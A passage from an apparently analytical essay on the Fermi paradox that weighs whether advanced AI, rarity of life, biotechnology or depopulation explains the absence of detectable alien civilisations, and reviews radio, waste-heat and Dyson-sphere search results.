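| Doubling time | Stage it represents | Visible period | Visible civilisations in the Galaxy at once | Visible period if K rises by 10¹⁵ |
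|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Before industry | 2,000 years | 20 | 5,000 years |
| 25 years | Late twentieth century | 500 years | 5 | 1,250 years |
| 5 years | Early AI | 100 years | 1 | 250 years |
| 1 year | Postbiological | 20 years | 0.2 | 50 years |

The fourth column uses Garrett's version of the Drake equation, with τ in place of L, and keeps its optimistic assumption that a new civilisation appears every century. The last column shows that the result depends only weakly on the assumed range. Making the range a billion times larger extends the visible period by a factor of just 2.5.

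From about 1930 to 1990, most of the power in Earth's radio signals came from a few strong transmitters using narrow frequency bands. Since then, huge numbers of weaker devices have spread their signals over wide bands. Garrett (2026) points out in *SETI's blind spot* that most searches still look for the older kind of signal.

Garrett calls this explanation a "transcendence filter", because it holds that civilisations survive but advance beyond what our instruments can detect. In an earlier paper, from 2024, he used almost the same formula to argue that AI ends civilisations within 100 to 200 years. Both explanations fit the lack of radio signals, so we cannot tell from it which is right.

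### Problems with the window

Nobody has measured K. Garrett takes the two longest doubling times from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge grew, and bases the five-year figure on progress in computing and AI. The millionfold range is his estimate of how much a single technology improves before it becomes obsolete, but he applies it to a growth rate averaged over all technologies. A civilisation could become far more capable overall while its radar or power stations changed little.

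Steady exponential growth can't last either. If K doubled every year, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰¹ in a thousand years, which is impossible for any physical quantity. Growth must therefore level off, and if it levels off below Kmax, the civilisation stays visible for as long as it survives.

Garrett describes the constant growth rate as a first approximation. A changing rate matters because AI cannot shorten the part of the visible period that comes before the AI transition. If a civilisation became detectable 75 years before its transition and K doubled every 25 years until then, K would double three times before the transition. Even if the other 17 doublings took only a year each, the civilisation would be visible for 92 years. The 20-year window applies only to a civilisation that becomes detectable after rapid growth begins.

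Exceptions are a bigger problem. Suppose a new civilisation appears every century and 99 in 100 are visible for 20 years. If the remaining one advances slowly and is visible for 2,000 years, slow civilisations will make up half of those visible at any moment. If it instead leaves a beacon running for a million years, about a hundred beacons should be transmitting now. *Blink and you'll miss it* lists long-lived beacons as a possible exception and says we might expect to have detected them already.

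Better technology could also make a civilisation easier to find. Garrett accepts that an advanced AI might build extremely powerful transmitters, and that narrowband signals remain an efficient way to attract attention at any level of technology. Kmax also depends on the observer. According to simulations he cites, an advanced civilisation could detect the combined leakage from Earth's mobile networks and radar, so signals we cannot detect may be obvious to an observer with better receivers.

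The window also explains only why we detect no signals, and leaves open why no settlers have reached the Solar System. If most of the 50 million civilisations that Garrett's inputs imply are still alive, they have had far more time to get here than if they had died young.

### Energy use and heat

Garrett himself recommends searching for waste heat and very large structures, which he thinks could remain visible for millions of years. Any large user of energy gives off heat whatever its technology, so Kmax limits detection only for some technologies, such as radio.

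Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put human energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. They find that if energy use on an Earth-like planet grows by about 1 per cent a year, waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. Energy use would double about 14 times in that period, six fewer than a civilisation needs to pass through Garrett's window. If energy use grew a millionfold along with K, a planet like Earth would have to shed about 170 times as much heat as it absorbs from the Sun, and its surface would reach about 1,000 kelvin in their simple model.

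A civilisation could avoid this by moving its industry into space. A million times today's human energy use is only about one part in 19 million of the Sun's output, too little to change a star's total brightness noticeably. But if energy use then doubled every year, a civilisation that had vanished from radio surveys would need only 24 more years to radiate as much waste heat as its star gives off in light.

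To stay hard to detect, an advancing civilisation must therefore gain abilities without using much more energy. Greater efficiency could help a great deal, since today's computers are still far from Landauer's limit. On Earth, however, AI companies plan to use more energy, which would make our civilisation easier to detect. The Terafab project that Ivliev describes aims, perhaps unrealistically, to produce one terawatt of computing capacity a year. At full power, each year's output would add about 5 per cent to present world energy use.

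### Ten possible futures for Earth

A series of papers on Earth's next thousand years can help show whether advanced technology is harder to see. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) builds ten scenarios by combining different kinds of economy, government, society and technology and rejecting inconsistent combinations. Technology keeps growing in four, but only in one does it grow fast enough to lead to interstellar expansion. In three, Earth's atmosphere looks the same as before agriculture, even though the civilisation has extensive technology.

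Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, then considered which of these civilisations astronomers could detect from 33 light-years away. NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, planned for the 2040s, might reveal eight. Seven would show unusual amounts of carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide from industry, and the eighth would have bright city lights. (That last detection assumes that the cities will still use sodium lamps in a thousand years.)

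The remaining two civilisations leave Earth's atmosphere clean and have most of their large-scale technology on Mars and Venus, where the observatory would find no clear sign of it. Humans know how to design a telescope that could reveal both civilisations by using the Sun's gravity as a lens. It would be about a thousand times as far from the Sun as Earth is.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) describes its eighth civilisation as post-biological, and this civilisation is among the easiest to detect. It has planet-wide engineering and a radio beacon meant to attract attention. If the beacon used 0.1 per cent of the civilisation's energy, a radio telescope comparable to the Square Kilometre Array could detect it in a twentieth of a second. A post-biological civilisation therefore need not be quiet, though this scenario does not show how often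 one would be. Haqq-Misra and colleagues stress that the scenarios are not probabilities, so eight detections in ten scenarios do not imply an 80 per cent chance of success. They also accept that some extensive technology may remain "indistinguishable from nature", in the writer Karl Schroeder's phrase.

Blanco and colleagues used the ten scenarios to test another possible reason for the silence, that civilisations collapse and recover and so are visible only some of the time. In their simulations, civilisations were active for 38 to 100 per cent of the thousand years. Even at 38 per cent, dormancy would reduce the number visible at any moment by a factor of less than three. Dormancy could explain the silence in a Galaxy with many civilisations only if they were dormant almost all the time.

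### Ivliev's quiet expansion

A civilisation could also spread between stars without being noticed. In a June 2026 preprint, Ivliev, an independent researcher, expects this of civilisations that pass a threshold, which he defines as having AI-run industry beyond the home planet. That industry must use local materials, make at least some of its critical parts, operate for centuries and launch interstellar probes. His rough guess is that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point.

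His ten-kilogram probe would take 10,000 years to travel 100 light-years at 1 per cent of the speed of light. A civilisation that launched one probe a year for 10,000 years could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems he counts within that distance. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

Besides being small, the probes would spend long periods dormant and send only brief signals, which would make them hard to notice. A careful civilisation would also limit how often they copied themselves. Ivliev argues that sending them out as backups is worthwhile when

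pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy or reset a civilisation without backups, V is the value it places on its survival and heritage, and c is the cost of the backups as a fraction of its energy budget. For a civilisation that uses 10¹⁶ watts, giving one probe a year its 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy would take about one part in 7 billion of the budget. If V is 1, meaning that the civilisation values its survival as much as its entire energy budget, the probes are worth launching whenever p is above one in 7 billion.

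The rule assumes that the backups work and do no harm. If the probes have a chance h of causing a fatal disaster over the same period, for instance by turning into rivals, the condition becomes pV > c + hV. When c is negligible, this reduces to p > h, so the decision depends on whether the probes prevent more disasters than they cause. Ivliev thinks strict limits on copying can control the danger. His argument also requires only some civilisations to accept the risk.

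Ivliev concludes that expansion by a civilisation past the threshold would be hard to see, and that old, stable civilisations past the threshold probably never arose in the part of the Galaxy from which they could have reached the Solar System. Universe Today gives a looser summary, in which successful civilisations exist in a "quiet" state. Ivliev also considers the possibilities that probes are here but undetected, that they are very sparse, or that every civilisation refuses to launch them. He prefers the explanation that no civilisation nearby reached the threshold, because it requires fewer civilisations to behave alike.

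The two parts of Ivliev's conclusion conflict to some extent, because the harder the probes are to detect, the weaker the evidence that they are absent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that old probes are in the Solar System. If past searches had only a 1 per cent chance of finding them, the lack of a discovery lowers that probability to 49.7 per cent. If the searches had a 90 per cent chance, it falls to 9 per cent. Ivliev says that searches for alien artefacts remain underdeveloped. He answers that hidden probes could explain the silence only if every civilisation and every probe stayed below our detection limits. That reply is good if many civilisations have sent probes here, but weaker if only one or two have.

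### What could count against undetectability

Some versions of this view make predictions that astronomers can test.

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio leakage fades quickly as technology advances | Few civilisations leak strong radio signals at any moment | Many planets with strong, steady leakage |
| Large structures outlast radio signals | Waste heat around some stars | Thorough surveys that find no such heat |
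| Expansion past Ivliev's threshold is quiet | Small probes and weak local signs of technology | A civilisation that uses much of its galaxy's energy |
| No old civilisation within reach passed the threshold | No ancient probes in the Solar System | One confirmed ancient probe |
| Advanced technology relies on unknown physics | Nothing specific | Nothing that present instruments could observe |

Ivliev concludes that expansion is quiet and that no old civilisation nearby got that far. These two claims should be tested separately. A small, ancient probe on the Moon would support the first but refute the second. If careful searches found nothing, he would count that as evidence that civilisations rarely pass the threshold. Someone who defended "quiet expansion" without saying which claim they meant could cite either result as support.

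If advanced civilisations use unknown physics and are perfectly hidden, we should expect to see no sign of them, but we should expect the same if they don't exist. The silence therefore doesn't favour either explanation. The claim that they use unknown physics would become testable if physicists discovered a new way to send information, because astronomers could then search for signals of that kind. *Blink and you'll miss it* suggests neutrinos and gravitational waves as possible carriers, and physicists can already detect both.

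Proponents can also appeal too easily to unknown physics when a more specific prediction fails. If surveys found no waste heat, for example, they could reply that advanced civilisations have found a way round thermodynamics. That would protect their view from the evidence by rejecting one of the best-tested laws in physics.

Astronomers might one day be able to watch a young civilisation fade from view and tell whether it had died or survived. If its radio signals and city lights stopped but long-lived industrial gases remained in the atmosphere, it might have died, though it could also have moved away. If those gases disappeared much faster than natural processes could remove them, somebody was probably still there removing them, which would be evidence that the civilisation had survived while becoming harder to detect. Astronomers would first have to find a civilisation and then observe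 it for decades.

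## The view that few civilisations ever reach AI

All the explanations so far for why we see no other civilisations assume that many of them build advanced AI. If hardly any get that far, we would see none whatever AI does. The case for this view rests mainly on how little anyone knows about the origin of life and on how late humans appeared in Earth's history. Some writers also point to other dangers that could end a civilisation before AI does, or alongside it.

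### How a large average can hide an empty Galaxy

People who use the Drake equation usually multiply together a single best guess for each factor, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a galaxy has a million habitable planets, and each must pass three steps to produce a technological civilisation. Nobody knows how difficult the steps are. Each has a 50 per cent chance of being easy, in which case every planet passes it, and a 50 per cent chance of being difficult, in which case only one planet in 10,000 does.

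| Difficult steps | Chance of this case | Civilisations expected | Chance of an empty galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 1 million | Practically zero |
| One | 3 in 8 | 100 | Practically zero |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Three | 1 in 8 | 0.000001 | Practically certain |

The average over all four cases is about 125,000 civilisations, but the chance of an empty galaxy is about 50 per cent. Nearly all of that average comes from the case where every step is easy, which has a one in eight chance. Someone who gave each step its average success rate, about one half, would also get 125,000 and would be astonished to find the galaxy empty.

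Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, give a similar example with nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and a chance of less than one in 10⁴³ that there are none. When they drew the factors at random from the full range, the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time.

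They then did the same for the Drake equation. For six of the factors they gave every power of ten within a range the same weight:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed each year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of living planets with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
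| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The remaining factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, is far more uncertain. They write it as

fl = 1 − exp(−λVt)

where λ is the rate at which life starts in a given volume of suitable chemicals, V is that volume and t is the time available. V alone is uncertain by at least 20 powers of ten, because the right reactions may happen only in thin films in unusual places. The rate λ is worse. If life needs a large molecule to form by chance, the waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's size, so a small disagreement about size becomes a huge one about time. Sandberg and colleagues centred their estimate of λVt on one origin of life per planet, which is generous, and gave it a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

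"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimated an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, but a median of 0.32. It put the chance that we are alone at 52 per cent for the Galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. A second method, which recombined other researchers' published guesses for each factor in the Drake equation, gave 30 and 10 per cent.

These figures exclude the silence. Including it raises the chance that we are alone to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the Galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe, depending on which observations one counts. Failed searches of nearby stars add only a few percentage points, while the absence of alien settlers adds far more, but only if civilisations tend to spread.

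The result depends mostly on how uncertain we are about how often life starts. With a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, about 40 per cent of the distribution lies below one origin of life per trillion planets, which would leave the Galaxy empty almost regardless of the other factors. With a standard deviation of ten powers of ten, only about 12 per cent lies below that rate. Anyone who thinks chemists already know roughly how life starts should therefore find the result less convincing, though I doubt that many chemists would claim to know this.

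When Sandberg and colleagues updated their estimate of each factor to account for the silence, the median for the origin of life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of civilisations fell by a factor of at most about two. The origin of life changed more because it was the least certain factor. The silence is therefore very weak evidence that civilisations end early, whether from AI or anything else. It would be stronger evidence if scientists could narrow the uncertainty about the steps before technology to less than seven powers of ten.

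The lack of radio signals needs even less explanation. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model planets that move at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and detectable technology, and estimate how likely Earth is to have received a signal during about 65 years of listening. A planet 200 light-years away counts only if it was transmitting at some point between 265 and 200 years ago. They think a detection range of hundreds of light-years is generous, and by their formula a sphere 300 light-years in radius holds about 460,000 stars, roughly one in 550,000 of the Galaxy's total. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance of contact was below 42 per cent, and it was below 6 per cent if planets typically need 4.5 billion years to produce detectable technology, as Earth did. The model doesn't include interstellar travel, so it can't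 explain the absence of settlers from other stars.

### Carter's hard steps

Earth's history offers a separate reason to think that civilisations are rare. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, the physicist Brandon Carter (2007) updates an argument he first made in 1983. It starts from the coincidence that intelligent life took nearly five billion years to appear on Earth, while the Sun will burn hydrogen for about ten billion. Evolution and the burning of stars are unrelated, so one would expect their timescales to differ enormously.

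If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a young Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match between the two timescales would be a coincidence. Carter preferred a third possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any star lasts. Almost no planet would then produce observers before its star became too old to support life, and the few observers who did exist would probably have appeared not long before that point.

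He attributed the difficulty to a small number of hard steps. The chance of completing one such step within a time t is about λt, where λ is the step's very low rate. When a second step has to follow the first, the two must share the available time. Adding up over every moment at which the first could happen gives λ₁λ₂t²/2, and for n steps in order the chance is

P(t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

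Doubling the time available therefore doubles the chance of completing one hard step, but multiplies the chance of completing five by 32. When there are many hard steps, the planets that complete them all tend to do so late in their habitable period. With n steps, the last comes on average after n/(n + 1) of that period.

| Hard steps | Average share of the period left | Time left in a six-billion-year period |
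|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 billion years |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 billion years |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1 billion years |
| 6 | 1/7 | 860 million years |
| 12 | 1/13 | 460 million years |

In 1983 Carter thought Earth had about half its habitable time left, which suggested one or two hard steps. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), his candidates were the genetic code and the last major advance in the brain. In more recent climate models, the brightening Sun makes Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. Carter now considers four to eight steps likely and five or six the best fit.

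The steps should also be spread fairly evenly through time. Carter's list runs from the origin of life through photosynthetic bacteria, complex cells, sexual reproduction and large animals to humans, and the dated gaps range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. These gaps fit the model reasonably well, but they are not a strong test of it, because the model allows a lot of scatter and nobody fixed the list before looking at the fossils. Other estimates of n range from four to twelve.

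Earth's timeline provides some evidence about the number of hard steps but almost none about how hard they were, because the rates cancel out of the timing formulas. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, show that the fossil dates remain possible even as the expected time for each step goes to infinity. A planet with observers would have much the same record whether a step normally takes a trillion years or 10³⁰. They start from very broad assumptions about four transitions and conclude that the typical times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many powers of ten. This conclusion depends partly on those assumptions, because the data cannot rule out enormous times that the assumptions treat as likely.

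Their model predicts that planets around red dwarfs are uninhabitable, which astronomers can check. These small stars outlive the Sun and make up about three-quarters of all stars. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to produce observers. If red dwarfs had suitable planets, most observers should live there, and it would be odd that we orbit a Sun-like star.

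### Whether the steps were really hard

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in 2025 by the geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues, proposes that there may have been no hard steps. The usual reason for thinking a step was improbable is that it happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for that.

An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened more often, with the evidence of the other cases since lost. Biologists long believed that complex cells had only once turned captured photosynthetic bacteria into working parts of themselves, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out a billion years ago, biologists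 would not know about them.

A step in the history of life may also have happened only once because the first success prevented a second. Early photosynthetic bacteria could have outcompeted any later rivals, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life began. A step could therefore be unique even if it was almost bound to happen.

Carter had found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed the appearance of humans for so long, but Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared soon after the air had enough oxygen for them. For the first 52 per cent of Earth's history, it held too little for complex cells or animals. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The atmosphere has reliably met those needs for only the last 9 per cent or so of Earth's history.

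Carter had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise may itself have been a hard step or the direct result of one. Mills and colleagues reply that oxygen may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis had begun, but they accept that if it wasn't, geological hard steps would remain. I think this is the weakest point in their alternative, because the time a planet needs to build up oxygen has no obvious connection with the lifetime of its star either. Carter's coincidence would still need explaining, in geology instead of biology. Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth may have been unusually slow, which would remove the puzzle, but nobody yet knows how Earth compares to other planets that have life.

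Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, technological civilisations should be common on old Earth-like planets, and the silence would again need an explanation such as AI. (Kipping thinks their criticism also weakens the "grabby aliens" model, which relies on hard steps.) If they show only that Carter's argument fails, the chemistry of life's origin would be as uncertain as before, and so would most of the case made by Sandberg and colleagues.

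Telescopes could help decide between them. If there are no hard steps, many Earth-like planets should have oxygen in their atmospheres, with more of it on older planets. If life began easily but photosynthesis was hard to evolve, astronomers should find many planets with simple life and hardly any with oxygen-rich air.

### Biotechnology as a rival to AI

A civilisation could pass every evolutionary step and still destroy itself without AI. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, argues that every evolved species has a system of heredity that sometimes fails, and that an intelligent species will want to repair it. The knowledge needed to repair it would also let people design diseases. Unlike nuclear arsenals, which a few leaders control, this knowledge could be available to thousands or millions of people.

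Let E be the number of people or groups able to end a civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that the civilisation lasts y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

This gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(E × P) and an average lifetime (L in the Drake equation) below 1/(E × P). To gauge E, Sotos counted almost 180,000 people who had each written at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years. If E reached a million and P were only one in a billion, half of all civilisations would be gone after about 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one in 10²⁴ would remain, which is severe enough for a Great Filter.

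The formula gives such extreme figures because it uses the same constant risk for every civilisation. Suppose instead that one civilisation in a hundred is a thousand times safer, through better defences or a gentler temperament. About 95 per cent of these would still exist after 56,000 years, so the overall survival rate would be nearly one in a hundred. Civilisations might also spread before they die out. With Sotos's figures, 74 per cent last three centuries, which may be long enough to settle another planet, and he counts each settled planet as a separate civilisation with its own risk.

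In one respect biotechnology is a better candidate than AI, because a virus that kills its makers cannot settle the Galaxy, though any self-sufficient machines the makers left behind still could. But the two dangers are hard to separate. Sotos would include in E any machine intelligence that had the means to end a civilisation. He also suggests that malware might destroy a society of machines more easily than a disease destroys a living one, because designed software varies less than living things do.

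### Depopulation and machine consciousness

Dougan proposes a slower end, through falling birth rates. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. He expects the figure to reach 1.5 in 2100 and settle near 1.35. The population would peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall to 10 million around 2549 and 10,000 around 3002. He thinks the same would happen to other species that have no predators, keep most of their young alive, invent contraception and become comfortable enough to want other things more than children.

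Dougan's fertility forecast for 2100 is lower than those he cites from the United Nations (1.8) and *The Lancet* (about 1.7), but his extrapolation beyond that date is a bigger problem because it assumes that everyone's fertility follows the same path for centuries. His later figures imply that the population shrinks by about 1.5 per cent a year. If 1 per cent of people belonged to communities that grew by 1 per cent a year while everyone else declined at that rate, those communities would be the majority after about 184 years, provided their children kept the same habits. Dougan uses evolution to explain why successful species have few young, but evolution also favours groups that keep having children.

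Depopulation would not come before AI either. On Dougan's timetable, billions of people are still alive in 2200, while Garrett expects AI to surpass human abilities within decades. Falling birth rates can explain why we see no sign of other civilisations only if their AI stops when its makers die out.

Dougan argues that if machines could become conscious, they would have colonised the Galaxy and we would see them. Since we don't, he concludes that machines never become conscious, but remain tools that stop operating when nobody needs them.

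The logic is valid, but the first premise depends on several assumptions. Somebody must have built advanced machines near enough and long enough ago for us to notice. Conscious machines must also want to expand, and must do so visibly. If any of these assumptions is false, the silence is not evidence about whether machines can be conscious. Even if conscious machines always expanded and unconscious ones never did, the inference would be weak. Someone might think it equally likely that machines can or cannot become conscious, and accept the 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. For that person, an empty sky is certain if machines cannot become conscious and 52 per cent likely if they can. Seeing an empty sky should therefore lower their belief that machines can become conscious from 50 per cent to 34 per cent.

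Dougan also gives no reason why expansion should need consciousness. Trees have spread across continents and, as far as anyone knows, have no experiences. A self-replicating probe has to find ore, repair itself and make copies, and whether it feels anything is a separate question. The absence of probes could count against the existence of machines that can run an industry unattended, whether or not they are conscious.

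The argument is circular as well. Depopulation explains the silence only if the machines stop, and Dougan's evidence that they stop is the silence.

### AI in a Galaxy with few civilisations

If few civilisations ever reach AI, we don't need AI to explain the silence, but it might still decide the fate of those that do reach it. If humanity is the first, there are no earlier AI transitions whose outcomes we could observe, so we can't use the silence to judge the danger. If we are also the only civilisation in the Galaxy, our AI transition could determine whether anyone ever settles the rest of it.

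## What searches for alien technology have ruled out

A galaxy with almost no civilisations and a galaxy full of quiet ones would look much the same to a casual observer. To tell them apart, astronomers have searched for radio signals, for waste heat from enormous industries and, much less thoroughly, for machines in the Solar System. They could spot a civilisation hundreds of millions of light years away if it used nearly all of its galaxy's starlight, but they could easily miss one like ours around a nearby star.

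### Radio signals

Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded programme, has carried out some of the largest radio searches. Its survey of 1,327 nearby stars, published by Danny Price and colleagues in 2020, covered frequencies from 1.10 to 3.45 gigahertz. Garrett cites it as part of the evidence for the silence. The telescopes pointed at a star for a few minutes, then away from it, and repeated this several times. A signal from the star should vanish whenever the telescope points away, while interference from phones and satellites usually persists. Software then searched for narrow signals that drifted in frequency, as they would if the transmitter were on a moving planet.

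The survey could have detected a transmitter 160 light years away that radiated several trillion watts in all directions, or a much weaker one beamed at Earth. It found none. The programme's best-known candidate came from a separate 2019 observation of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. That signal passed the pointing test, but analysts later found similar signals at related frequencies that came from human electronics.

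The 3/n rule used earlier for expanding civilisations implies that at most about one star in 440 has a detectable transmitter. This limit covers only transmitters that were switched on, strong enough and in the right frequency band at the time. It would still allow more than 200 million transmitters in the Galaxy. If there were a million, scattered at random, the chance that the sample included even one would be about 1.3 per cent.

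A radio telescope also observes the stars behind its target. By counting those background stars, Garrett and two colleagues raised the sample to 288,315 stars. Most of the added stars are far away, however, and the power needed for detection grows with the square of the distance, so a transmitter a hundred times as far away has to be ten thousand times as powerful.

In 2018 the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues estimated how much of the "cosmic haystack" radio searches had covered. A signal could come from any direction and distance, at any frequency, strength and bandwidth, and it might repeat only rarely. The researchers treated each of these properties as a dimension of one space and added up the volume that the main surveys had examined. The surveys had covered about 6 parts in a billion billion of that space, roughly the volume of a large hot tub compared with that of Earth's oceans.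 Even if surveys since then had covered a million times as much, the share would be only about one part in 170 billion.

The fraction depends on how one defines the haystack. It is not the probability of having missed a civilisation, because a civilisation that wanted attention would choose a strong signal at a convenient frequency, and surveys have concentrated on such signals. The estimate does show that radio silence is weak evidence of an empty Galaxy. The evidence is even weaker if civilisations use detectable radio only briefly, as *Blink and you'll miss it* suggests.

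### Why a large energy user must glow

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) starts from the fact that a civilisation in a steady state must get rid of energy as fast as it acquires it. The project behind that paper, G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies), describes the balance with four quantities, each a fraction of the starlight available:

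α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the starlight collected, ε is energy from other sources, γ is waste heat, and ν is energy that leaves in some other form, such as a radio beam. Computing, manufacturing and life support eventually turn the energy they use into heat, so γ should usually be close to α + ε.

The temperature of the heat depends on the size of the surface that radiates it. Suppose a shell at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun absorbs all the star's light. The shell warms up until its outer surface radiates as much power as it absorbs:

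T = [L / (4πr²σ)]^(1/4)

L is the star's output (3.8 × 10²⁶ watts), r is the radius of the shell (1.5 × 10¹¹ metres) and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴). Each square metre has to radiate about 1,360 watts, which requires a temperature of 394 K, or about 120 °C. At that temperature the shell shines most brightly at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, whereas the Sun's light peaks at 0.5 micrometres. Doubling the radius lowers the temperature to 278 K and moves the peak to about 10 micrometres.

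Even a partial shell could be noticeable in the mid-infrared, because ordinary stars are faint there. If collectors at 300 K captured a tenth of a Sun-like star's light, the star would look 10 per cent dimmer to the eye but about 60 times as bright at 12 micrometres.

A civilisation could try to avoid this glow by storing the energy, but storing all of the Sun's output for one year would mean holding more than 50 times the energy needed to blow the Earth apart. It could send the energy away in narrow beams that miss us, but it could not use that energy for anything else. A larger, colder shell would shift the heat to longer wavelengths, where other telescopes can look for it. The civilisation could also use less energy, since a tenth of the Sun's light is still about two trillion times what humanity uses now.

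### Whole galaxies

Annis set the first upper limit on waste heat from whole galaxies in 1999, in work separate from his gamma-ray burst model. G-HAT then examined about a thousand times as many galaxies using NASA's WISE satellite, which mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres.

The main result is that none of the roughly 100,000 galaxies that WISE could resolve turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared waste heat (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*). Fifty were bright enough that they could have been turning over half of their starlight into heat. The search began with 202,851 sources that looked larger than a point at 12 micrometres. Griffith and colleagues removed artefacts, stars and crowded regions of the sky, inspected the remaining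 75,846 images by eye and listed the 563 reddest objects.

Infrared glow alone doesn't make those fifty galaxies candidates for alien technology, because dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared. One of the fifty is Arp 220, a well-known pair of merging galaxies full of dust and new stars. This natural glow is also why the limit is so loose. Waste heat equal to a few per cent of the starlight would stand out in an elliptical galaxy with little dust, but the colour cuts that removed stars from the sample also removed many ellipticals.

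Radio measurements can help to distinguish naturally heated dust from the waste heat of alien technology. Massive young stars heat the dust around them and soon explode, producing electrons that emit radio waves, so galaxies that are bright in the infrared are normally bright in radio too. Waste heat would add infrared light without the matching radio emission. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) applies this test to 93 of the G-HAT sources and finds that they typically follow the natural pattern. *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (2021) extends it to 16,367 galaxies and finds 21 with unusually little radio emission for their infrared brightness. Four of those are also very red, and two of the four have been studied so little that the paper keeps them as possible hosts of a civilisation. A lack of study is only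 a weak reason to suspect one, but these two galaxies can't be ruled out without more observations.

WISE would miss a galaxy wrapped in very cold collectors. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, looked for such galaxies at longer wavelengths and found none among some three million. The search could have detected a galaxy like the Milky Way, if completely shrouded, up to about 2.3 billion light years away. He concluded that civilisations that shroud whole galaxies are so rare that they effectively do not exist in the observable universe.

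Two papers from 2026 are more cautious. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) notes that Lacki's limits apply only to galaxies that are completely cloaked and very cold. It describes earlier mid-infrared limits as conservative, because naturally dusty galaxies kept them from falling below 50 to 80 per cent of the starlight. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses newer WISE measurements to set a limit for each galaxy, then combines the limits with the same 3/n rule that applies to radio surveys. A civilisation that used 20 per cent of the light from every star in a dusty galaxy could still go unnoticed.

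The searches do, however, tightly limit the most extreme kind of expansion. Garrett's optimistic inputs imply 50 million civilisations over the Milky Way's history. If the G-HAT galaxies were similar on average, they have produced about five trillion civilisations, none of which took over more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. The chance of an AI transition leading to expansion on that scale would have to be below about one in 1.7 trillion. Either civilisations are far rarer than Garrett's inputs imply, or almost none of them expand that much.

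That calculation treats every galaxy as a separate test, which is reasonable if expanders stay in their own galaxies. If they cross between galaxies, neighbours share the same fate. One of Kipping's waves, at a tenth of the speed of light, could have covered about three million galaxies by now, so the whole G-HAT sample might lie inside or outside a single wave. In that case 100,000 empty galaxies amount to only a few independent tests. (Whether we would be here to observe such a wave is a separate problem.)

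### Dyson spheres around nearby stars

Surveys of whole galaxies would not detect a civilisation that never left its own star. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, searches individual stars for partial Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that catch part of a star's light. Its first paper, in 2022, examined more than 100 million stars and concluded that at most about one in 100,000 could have such a swarm. That limit applies only to the swarms easiest to detect, and it would still allow a million of them among 100 billion stars.

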